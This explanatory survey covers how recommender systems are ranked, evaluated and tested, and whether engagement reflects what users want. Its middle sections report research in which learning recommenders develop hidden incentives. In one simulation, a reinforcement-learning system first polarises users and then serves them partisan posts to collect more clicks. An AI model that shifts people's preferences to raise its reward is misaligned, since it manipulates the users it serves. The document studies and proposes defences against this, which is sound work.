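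Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. If that extra time mostly reflected better tweets, the ratings should have been clearly higher too. So the audit gives some support to the inconsistent-preferences model, at least for politics, but not to the stronger claim that engagement ranking generally shows people things they don't want.

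The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past most of them. The chronological feed is also not a neutral baseline, because the ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write.

The researchers also used the answers to build a third feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the other side. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly without the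 shift toward the reader's own side. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they couldn't show what a platform could do with its whole pool.

Testing whether hostile content makes people use a platform more would require hiding it from randomly chosen users for several weeks and comparing their use of the platform with other people's. Comparing two feeds at one moment can't show this. If the users who had hostile content hidden spent less time on the platform, a company that judged the change by time spent would reject it, whether or not those users were better off.

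Criticism of the feed has continued since Twitter became X. In August 2026, the technology site Engadget covered research on posts that provoke anger (Bonk, *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, 2026). Evidence that a feed promotes such posts doesn't show whether its users want them. Finding that out requires ratings like those in the 2023 audit.

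### Inferring value from behaviour

Engagement contains some information about value, which a platform could try to extract. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) borrow a method that social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life. They treat whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and try to estimate the probability of a yes from everything the user did.

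To do this, they need an anchor, meaning one behaviour whose relation to value they assume. They chose clicks on Twitter's "See less often" button, assuming that a user who clicks it almost certainly doesn't value the tweet.

An invented example shows how this one assumption can be used to estimate how often people value the tweets they engage with. Suppose that users click "See less often" on 1% of all tweets, and that they value half of all tweets, which is the paper's starting assumption. All of the clicks fall on the half that users don't value, so the click rate within that half is 2%. If the rate is 0.2% among tweets that people retweeted, a tenth of that 2%, then they didn't value a tenth of the tweets they retweeted and valued the other 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for tweets they replied to if the rate there is 0.8%, and 55% for tweets they clicked on if it is 0.9%.

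This shortcut works only if users who don't want a tweet are equally likely to press the button regardless of how else they engaged with it. The full method allows for some dependence between behaviours, such as having to click on a tweet before replying to it. When Milli and colleagues applied it to data from millions of Twitter users, they found the same order as in the example, with retweets as the strongest evidence of value, then replies, then clicks. Researchers can also use the method to interpret combinations of behaviours, which they can't do with a weighted sum.

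However, the full method also assumes that the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose were more valuable, on average, than the tweets Twitter recommended at random, and it compares the two groups. The researchers call this approach rough and say it should be used with care. If the algorithm had been trained to get clicks, its choices would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value, and the new target would partly reflect the old one.

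The choice of anchor also largely determines what "value" means. If the anchor is "See less often", a valued tweet is roughly one unlike the tweets that people complain about, which is a lower standard than a tweet they were glad to have read.

Most platforms still use a weighted sum, so it is useful to know what makes a good weight. Milli and colleagues, in *Choosing the Right Weights*, propose three criteria. A behaviour is faithful to value if people do it much more often with items they value on reflection than with items they don't. It resists gaming if creators find it costly to increase artificially. And it is noisy if a model can't predict it precisely, often because the behaviour is rare. If the platform wants to show users the more valuable item as often as possible, they prove that the best weight on a behaviour is proportional to

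$$\frac{\text{faithfulness to value}}{\text{variance of the prediction}}.$$

Suppose a "love" reaction has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 3, while a like has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 1. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 0.2 and 0.4, so the like should get twice the weight even though it tracks value less faithfully.

Surprisingly, this formula doesn't include resistance to gaming. In the model, gaming is equally hard for two competing creators, so they put the same effort into it and their order doesn't change. Both would be better off without that effort, so the weights that are best for creators do favour behaviours that are hard to game. But gaming doesn't change an item's value in the model. In practice, misleading titles waste viewers' time, so a platform should probably consider gaming for users' sake too.

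The researchers tested their formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They calculated weights for six reactions from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the most-viewed links of the next month. The formula selected links with more value to users, less misinformation and better sources than those selected by Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes, or by weights based on faithfulness alone.

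The result about value is weak evidence because the researchers defined a link's value by how closely the reactions to it correlate with "love" reactions, which are themselves a kind of engagement. The results on misinformation and source quality are more convincing because those measures came from fact-checkers and expert ratings, which the formula doesn't use. Nobody saw the reordered links, so the exercise can't show how users or creators would have responded.

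### Quality scores, surveys and retention

Platform staff have more direct experience with alternatives to engagement, though much of it is unpublished. Cunningham and colleagues base their findings on a workshop of 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute, and add public evidence where they can. They conclude that ranking by engagement increases retention, and that adding other signals can increase it further.

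One such signal is a quality score, which rates an item the same for every viewer. Paid raters, models or simple rules can supply it. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. As in Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality adjustments, a short test would have favoured the version that later did worse by the company's own measure.

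Many workshop participants had also found that content with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, most strongly for political and health content. In a 2020 analysis, Facebook found that users were more likely than average to call the most widely spread one or two percent of posts "bad for the world" and less likely to call them "good for the world". In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank political and health content differently. Similarly, the engagement ranking in the Twitter audit did worst on politics.

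Who engages can be more informative than how many people do. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that got engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments popular with one side. Workshop participants also thought that responses that take more effort, such as longer comments, bookmarks and follows, predict retention better than quick or passive ones.

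Platforms can also ask people about particular items, for instance whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys. Some platforms, including YouTube and Facebook, also train models to predict the answers. The predictions can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model explained only about 4% of the variation. Several platforms said the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others, so a feed that relies on it may be good at choosing cat videos but bad at choosing political posts.

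Settings such as "see less like this" let users give another kind of explicit feedback. Few people use them, but when they do, their choices agree well with surveys and quality scores. This lends some support to using "See less often" as an anchor.

Higher retention makes these signals attractive to platforms, but it doesn't prove that users benefit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered self decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions. The argument weakens when a person arrives through a video embedded on another site, because the considered self never decided to visit. Habit can also lead people to visit without that decision.

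### The trouble with asking people

Surveys of stated preferences can also mislead, because most people ignore them and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose that half of 10,000 viewers are satisfied with a video, and that 3% of the satisfied viewers answer a survey, against 1% of the others. The platform gets 150 favourable answers and 50 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 75% of viewers are satisfied. Surveying a random sample doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from who replies. A model trained on these answers would learn the same bias and apply it to everyone.

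The bias matters less when a platform is only comparing two versions. If a new version satisfies 60% of viewers and response rates stay the same, the survey result rises from 75% to about 82%. Both figures are too high, but they rank the versions correctly. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new version also changes who answers, for example by driving dissatisfied people away before they see the survey.

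People may also answer surveys as the person they would like to be. Someone who asks for documentaries and then watches football highlights may be giving in to impulse, as in the inconsistent-preferences model, or may have given the more respectable answer. Neither the behaviour nor the survey can show which explanation is right. An answer given seconds after a video may also differ from one given the next day. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a project by outside researchers and Meta employees that allows for more reflection. It changes Facebook's ranking for users who choose to take part, so that the ranking responds to their feedback over several months.

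No definition of value is neutral, and better surveys wouldn't change that. "Was this worth your time?" and "Is this good for the world?" are both reasonable questions, but optimising for one would produce a different feed from optimising for the other. Someone has to choose the question, just as someone has to choose an anchor or decide whether impulsive enjoyment counts. The same is true of engagement, since giving replies a weight of 5 is also a judgement about what is worth showing people, and users are less likely to notice it than a survey question.

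It therefore makes sense to use surveys and engagement data to check each other. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly to learn where engagement can be trusted. If changes that raise engagement on science videos also tend to make survey answers more favourable, a platform can keep learning from its much larger record of behaviour on those videos. If the two diverge on celebrity gossip or politics, it should give engagement less weight for those subjects. This requires far fewer answers than ranking every item by survey, and the answers don't have to be right about each item.

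## Can a recommender come to pursue a target that nobody chose?

A better score in surveys or engagement data can mean that the system has become better at finding what users want, or that users have changed and are now easier to please. A platform that records only the score can't tell which has happened.

Suppose a feed shows one item at a time and counts clicks. A user clicks on cooking videos half the time, however many the feed shows. They click on videos of political quarrels only 20% of the time at first, but each one raises that chance by 10 percentage points, up to 80%. A short-sighted rule shows whatever is most likely to get a click now, so it shows only cooking. A long-horizon rule picks the sequence with the highest expected number of clicks in total.

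| Items shown | Expected clicks, cooking only | Expected clicks, quarrels only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Over ten items, the long-horizon rule shows only quarrels and gets 5.9 clicks, compared with 5.0 for the short-sighted rule. Nobody decided that the user should become fond of quarrels, and the rule has no term for it, but the change in taste happens to lead to more clicks.

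The arithmetic would be the same if the second item were jazz and the user came to love it. So changing someone's taste isn't necessarily harmful, and we can't tell from the click total which changes are harmful.

### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

Keeping a recommender short-sighted may not be enough to stop it from pursuing a target that nobody chose, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause it by changing what a given user wants or who keeps using the service. For example, if it drives away users whose choices are hard to predict, its average accuracy rises even though it predicts the remaining users no better than before.

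Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't act on it. The incentive to change users normally stays hidden when a learner is trained only on immediate rewards, because the benefit comes later. But a second process that selects among learners by their results can produce learners that act on it.

Their simplest demonstration is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes one point off the next. An agent trained only on the current reward should always defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated, giving up current reward for future reward, although the reward function had not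 changed. Cooperation was more common when populations were larger and replacement was more frequent.

Setting an agent to ignore future rewards can fail to make it short-sighted, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a standard learning method with this setting still cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It therefore credited cooperation with points that came from cooperating in the previous round.

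Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing a topic always raised a reader's interest in it, and readers came back more often if they liked the top article. When the researchers selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy, accuracy rose sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. At equal accuracy, selection increased these changes only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers built the shift in interests into the simulation, so the results show that selection can amplify such a shift but not that real readers respond this way.

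Platforms do have an outer loop, since they keep whichever version wins an A/B test. In the cooking example, suppose one of two short-sighted versions overestimates the user's interest in quarrels and therefore shows them. The platform would reject that version after a five-item test but release it after a ten-item test. Longer tests would have caught the eventual fall in activity in Facebook's experiment with fewer quality adjustments, but they can also favour a version because it changes users' tastes. Selection by A/B test is much weaker than population-based training, though, so any such effect would probably build up slowly.

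Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the next learner benefits from any change the previous one made. On a platform, this would resemble moving users between versions of the recommender every day. Context swapping mostly worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

The incentive is easier to see in a system designed to plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect the largest total reward over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out that recommendations can affect a user's opinions, opinions affect later clicks, and clicks are the reward. If a change in the user's opinions raises the total reward, the system can learn to cause that change, which Kasirzadeh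 and Evans call user tampering.

They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. Identifying the second requires comparing the system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the real system ever recommends something different, it is exploiting user tampering. This definition is precise but hard to apply outside a simulation, because no platform can train a recommender under that condition.

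In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed 30 political posts to one of five artificial users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each post. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing a post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This effect is a simplified version of one found in research on real social media users.

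The trained system developed a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter identifying what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, when they had become more partisan, it showed them left-wing posts. It used the same strategy for right-wing users, with left-wing and right-wing posts swapped. The centrist user, whose opinions the system couldn't shift, mostly got centrist posts.

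A crude strategy performed about as well as the manipulative one. It picked posts at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a platform would lose little by ruling out the manipulative strategy, if it could detect it.

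### Putting a price on changed preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to detect such preference shifts before release. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then score the recommended items again, using the preferences the user would otherwise have had.

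One comparison uses the user's initial preferences. In the cooking example, ten quarrel videos earn 5.9 clicks from the changed user but would earn only 2.0 from the original one. Ten cooking videos earn 5.0 from both. If the platform adds the two scores together, cooking wins by 10.0 to 7.9. A second comparison uses "natural" preferences, meaning those the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, because people's tastes also change without any help. The full objective is

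$$E_{\text{actual}} + \nu_1 E_{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 E_{\text{natural}},$$

where each $E$ is the engagement that the recommended items would get under one set of preferences, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the comparisons count. Carroll and colleagues weighted all three terms equally and tested the method on simulated users.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
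|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value by the users' initial preferences. The penalty reversed that negative value but reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though it was 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. It was only 8% compared with the short-sighted system, which a cautious platform might otherwise use.

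These users were also designed so that a recommender would gain by manipulating them, because they chose more predictably once they had certain tastes. When the researchers estimated the effects from past records, as a real platform would have to, the estimates overrated the unpenalised system (a combined score of 8.91, when the true one was 6.33) but still ranked it below the penalised one. The choice of baseline is also debatable, since a random feed influences people as well. The penalty would apply to a harmless change, such as a new love of jazz, as much as to a harmful one, such as a new love of quarrels.

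### Long-horizon recommenders on live platforms

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice. Since then, more companies have reported training recommenders on delayed rewards. YouTube's 2024 ranking function counted the future reward expected after a click. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio service that bases the reward for a recommendation on how many days the user listens to the item in the 60 days after discovering it. This picks out unusually "sticky" items, which people may love or may just find habit-forming.

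The reported gains in retention are small. Kuaishou trained a model on the lifelong value of the relationship between each viewer and each author. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the model raised watch time on the short-video feed by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the company considers highly significant at its size. Pinterest trained a model to predict whether people would return to items they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on such return visits rose by roughly 1% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group.

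Some generative recommenders also improve retention, but this doesn't show that they were trained to do so. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version of OneRec for Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, with separate components for watch time, sharing and new content. A test measured a 0.19% rise in the number of users still active after seven days. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers an earlier version, calls time in the app the most important metric. It found that reinforcement learning from real users' feedback tended to increase time in the app, whereas learning from a model of their responses favoured likes and other interactions.

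*RecoMind* (2025) found a much larger effect when it compared reinforcement learning with a one-step rule on a video platform with 40 million users. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number of watches lasting at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The system plans only within a single session, which leaves little time for lasting changes in taste, though it could still affect mood or make it harder to stop watching.

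None of these results shows whether the recommender served users better or changed them. A platform could find out by giving users in both arms the same unpersonalised selection after the test and comparing what they choose. Returning everyone to the normal feed wouldn't be enough, because it would still draw on the different histories the two arms had built up.

### Field evidence that feeds change people

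An experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. For a week in 2022, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one such video. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users in the treatment arm with 100,000 in the control arm. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treatment arm during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

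Luo and colleagues argue that some users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had rarely shown them any and so had never learned this. In their account, the campaign produced the missing data and the recommender adjusted. The mix of recommended videos did change for weeks, with more games and anime and fewer books and news, which supports the idea that the system updated itself.

But the videos may also have worked as advertisements that created new interest. Users played a larger share of what the feed recommended in almost every category, which could mean either that the system matched them better or that their tastes had changed. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, while games gained 3.9%, which is odd if the main discovery was that users liked celebrities. The mix could also have changed partly because people stayed up later and watched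 different things at that hour. Whatever the explanation, the recommender was still pursuing engagement, its usual target. Nobody had chosen more late-night use, and the campaign was meant to reduce it.

The clearest evidence of a lasting effect on users comes from X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 Americans to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% against 8.0%). Moving existing users of the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through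 the algorithm.

That asymmetry could also arise because the people who started on the chronological feed, a minority who had rejected the default, respond differently to an algorithm. The feed changed opinions, but the experiment doesn't show that X's system gained by changing them, which user tampering requires.

Other experiments found little lasting change or none. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that, in a field experiment with more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users, reducing content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months had no measurable effect on beliefs or polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that changing how many hostile political posts people saw slightly shifted their feelings toward the opposing party, and that the shift was still present in a survey after the experiment.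 Showing fewer of these posts made people less angry while they used the feed, but not afterwards, and had no measurable effect on how often they opened the platform. A recommender rewarded for visits may therefore gain little by making people hostile.

These results suggest that large, quick changes in belief are unlikely. They are weaker evidence about changes in taste, since someone can learn to click on quarrels without changing their beliefs.

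### What creators learn

Ranking also changes what there is to recommend. Suppose that half of all posts are calm and half are angry, and that the feed gives each angry post 1.5 times as many views as a calm one. If creators divide each month's posts in proportion to the views each kind received the month before, the angry share rises to 60% after one month, 69% after two and 77% after three, even though users' tastes and the ranking formula stay the same.

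*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, treats ranking as a "selection environment" for messages. It starts from the apparent conflict between the X experiment and the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, where changing people's feeds had no measurable effect on several political attitudes. These experiments tested whether a feed changes its reader. But a feed could also change what is available to read, even if it changed no reader's beliefs, because people who post learn which messages spread. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because they changed what readers saw and not what creators gained by posting.

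Better evidence comes from newspapers. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched the print and online headlines of major American papers and found that the online ones were more slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its ranking, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved toward that of the print ones. Shen didn't assign the change at random, so other events at the time could have contributed. But editors responded to the announcement before they could have learned much from new traffic figures, which suggests that they were deliberately writing for the algorithm.

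Creators can also adapt without understanding the algorithm. *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media* (Margolin and Wang, 2025) describes "propagation hunting", in which people post many messages to find the few that go viral. Ordinary users respond to rewards too. In experiments reported in *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026), people whose posts were rewarded with a "Trust" button went on to share more accurate posts, even when those were less interesting.

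Evidence on how much adaptation lowers quality comes mainly from simulations. In *CHASE* (2026), language models played creators who rewrote documents over 20 rounds to please a fixed ranking model. The features the ranker rewarded became a worse guide to quality, as judged by a separate model, though the pattern varied a lot between the six subject areas. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models a platform that shows each new video to a few viewers before promoting it. If the amount of new content triples and everything added is mass-produced to just pass that trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top pool. This is close to a worst case because the model assumes that all the added videos pass.

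Comparing two feeds can also easily miss how creators adapt to a ranking. Milli and colleagues warn that their Twitter audit may have understated the effects of engagement ranking because the ranking influences the tweets in both feeds. An ordinary A/B test on users has the same problem, since both arms draw on the same supply of posts. If only 1% of users have the new ranking, creators have little reason to change what they make until the platform releases it to everyone.

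## How does a platform decide that a new version is better?

Large platforms still decide what to release mainly through A/B tests, although these can miss how creators adapt to a new ranking. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the working knowledge of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Tests typically last from three days to three months, and most last two weeks or less.

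### From proposal to release

Suppose a team at a video service wants its value model to include the predicted chance that a viewer will follow the creator. The team first tests the idea offline, using records collected under the old version. It can check whether the new model predicts follows accurately and how it would have reordered past feeds. This exposes nobody to the change, but the records only cover videos that the old version showed. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) notes that offline and online results have repeatedly contradicted each other. Platforms therefore base the decision on the A/B test.

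If the offline results look good, the team shows the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 0.1%, and raises the share in steps. At 0.1% the team would notice a feed that fails to load, but not a slight change in users' behaviour. The full test might then put 1% of users in each arm for two weeks.

The new version has to improve the launch metric, which in this example is the average number of minutes watched per day. The team also checks guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount. These might include crashes, advertising revenue and reports of harmful videos. Under these rules, a version that halved the number of reports but left viewing time unchanged would not qualify for release.

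Guardrails also give false alarms. If a test has 20 independent guardrails and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing worse by luck, about 40% of harmless versions will fail at least one. Someone therefore has to review the results and decide which failures to take seriously. According to Sigerson and colleagues, this decision often depends on drawbacks and benefits that the metrics don't capture, as well as on the estimated effects. If the reviewers approve, the service releases the new version to everyone, or sometimes to everyone except a holdout group.

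### How launch decisions add up

When a platform repeatedly releases the changes that raise its launch metric, it also raises whatever tends to accompany that metric, even if none of the feed's models predicts either. Suppose a platform tests 100 changes a year, of which 50 would raise viewing time by 0.1% and 50 would lower it by 0.1%. If it releases only the 50 that raise viewing time, viewing time grows by about 5% a year.

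Suppose also that 30 of the 50 released changes each raise the number of people who regret their evening's viewing by 0.1%, and that the other 20 each lower it by the same amount. Of the 50 rejected changes, 20 would have raised it by 0.1% and 30 would have lowered it by 0.1%. The 100 proposals together would have no net effect on regret, but the 50 releases raise it by about 1% a year. The service neither measures nor predicts regret, so its records would not show the increase.

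Netflix tries to optimise the rule it uses to decide which new versions to launch. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company used 123 past tests to estimate how much each candidate rule would have added to its main long-term metric. Many of these tests aimed to raise engagement through better recommendations. Netflix then adopted a new short-term metric and has since computed it for 257 tests.

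### How many people a test needs

A test needs more people when the effect is small compared with the ordinary differences between users. A common rule of thumb gives the number required in each arm:

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measure across users and $\delta$ is the smallest change that the platform wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. Both conditions hold when $\delta$ is about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the arms and equals $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, which people round up.

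Suppose daily use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes and a platform wants to detect a change of 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds. It needs 16 × 40² / 0.25² = 409,600 people in each arm of the test. A platform with 100 million users can fill both arms with less than 1% of them.

Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000 during the test, and a new version raises this rate by 10%, so $\delta$ is 0.00001. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, $\sigma^2$ is about equal to the rate itself, here 0.0001. The rule gives 16 × 0.0001 / 0.00001² = 16 million people per arm, or 39 times as many.

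So an ordinary test can detect 15 extra seconds of viewing but will usually miss the rise in harm. With 410,000 people per arm, the service should expect about 41 cases in the control arm and 45 in the treatment arm. Chance alone typically moves that difference by about 9 cases, so the test has only about a 6% chance of detecting the rise. It could reliably detect only an increase of more than 60%. Yet if the service releases this version to 100 million users, about 1,000 more people will be harmed over a period as long as the test.

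How much a guardrail protects users therefore depends on whether the test must show harm or rule it out. If the service observes 41 and 45 cases, the true change could plausibly range from a fall of a third to a rise of a half. A rule that blocks a release only when harm has clearly increased would let this version through, while a rule that requires the test to exclude an increase of more than 10% would block it, along with almost every other version tested at this size.

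Common harms are much easier to detect. If 5% of users report in a survey that someone bullied them in the past week, the service needs about 30,000 answers per arm to detect a 10% rise. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Meta has run a survey that asks about experiences such as bullying and misinformation over the previous seven days. In 2020, Instagram compared users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, but no less common.

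Changes in broad measures such as well-being are harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400 survey answers per arm, but detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. If 2% of people respond, the platform has to ask 8 million people per arm to detect the smaller effect. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its shift to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and those held out of it for six months. Even with half of those people in each group, the survey would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.02 standard deviations. An average can also hide a concentrated effect, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth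 of them.

### What changes after the first two weeks

Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. The experts who worked with Sigerson and colleagues agreed that reversals are rare and that published work probably overstates how common they are because they make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

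But the exceptions the experts listed include changes to the quality or relevance of content, which ranking teams make all the time. The YouTube and Facebook quality adjustments discussed earlier are examples. In another, Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People at first put more effort into refining their searches, which a careless team could have counted as engagement, and then gradually came back less often. The reassuring evidence is also selective, since platforms tend to end tests early when the results are strongly positive or negative and keep only a few running for long.

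The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. Some effects fade as the novelty wears off. When Pinterest tested badges, the increase in daily users was 7% at first but later fell to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, it will have reached only 28% of it after 14 days. Detecting the effect at that point takes 13 times as many people as detecting it at full size.

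Google found a way to measure such slow changes directly. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see poor ads on the search page learn to ignore ads in general. During the test, the immediate effect of showing different ads hid the slower change in habits. The researchers therefore showed both arms the same ads after the test, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned.

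This design reveals the change in users' habits only after the test ends, so the Google team added another group. Each day they picked a fresh set of users from a large pool that normally got the old version and gave them the new one for that day only. By comparing these users with people who had been on the new version for weeks, the team could measure the change in habits as it happened. In tests of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level. Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so someone who deleted their cookies would have looked like a new user.

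Each study took about three months. Google used the results to build a launch metric that accounts for the learned effect, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the reduction was good for both users and the business. A team judging by immediate revenue would probably have kept the ads.

Even a three-month test can be too short. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that the music service Pandora ran for 21 months from June 2014, with almost 35 million listeners. Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, a different combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% of listeners were the control group. Because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser and changed the ad settings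 only in its mobile apps, the nine groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

By the last month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1%. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months and ended up three times as large as after one month. Only about 18% of the loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came in roughly equal parts from people listening on fewer days and from people not listening at all that month. A launch metric based on session length would therefore have missed most of the loss.

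More ads also led more people to buy an ad-free subscription. A later Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, followed more than seven million users for 18 months. The effect on subscriptions levelled off in under six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year to do so. A six-month test would have measured nearly all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening, making extra ads look better than they were.

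In an experiment that ran for more than a year, Facebook sent users fewer notifications, keeping only the relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues, citing Meta's own 2022 account, report that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. If Facebook had decided after two weeks, using time spent as its launch metric, it would have gone back to sending more notifications.

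### Users who leave

A new version also changes who remains on the service, and a short test ends before this has happened. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, studies this with a model in which the same number of people join in every period and existing users leave with probability

$$(1-q)(1-e),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the user's recommendations and $e$ is a kind of loyalty that the platform can't observe. In Ma's main example, half of the new users get good recommendations ($q = 0.75$) and half get poor ones ($q = 0.25$). Loyalty is high for half of each group and low for the other half. The well-served users stay longer, so they make up three quarters of the people on the service at any time.

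The platform then tests a version that raises quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for the poorly served users but lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the well-served ones. Ma's formulas give the following results.

| | Old version | New version, first period | New version, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users who leave each period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users (old version = 100) | 100 | 100.4 | 96.5 |

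The test shows better recommendations and fewer departures, but the service eventually loses 3.5% of its users. The gain comes early because poorly served users used to leave quickly. The loss among the loyal majority is small each period but lasts much longer. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period. If a period is one month, as it might be for a subscription service, a test lasting half a year would still favour the wrong version.

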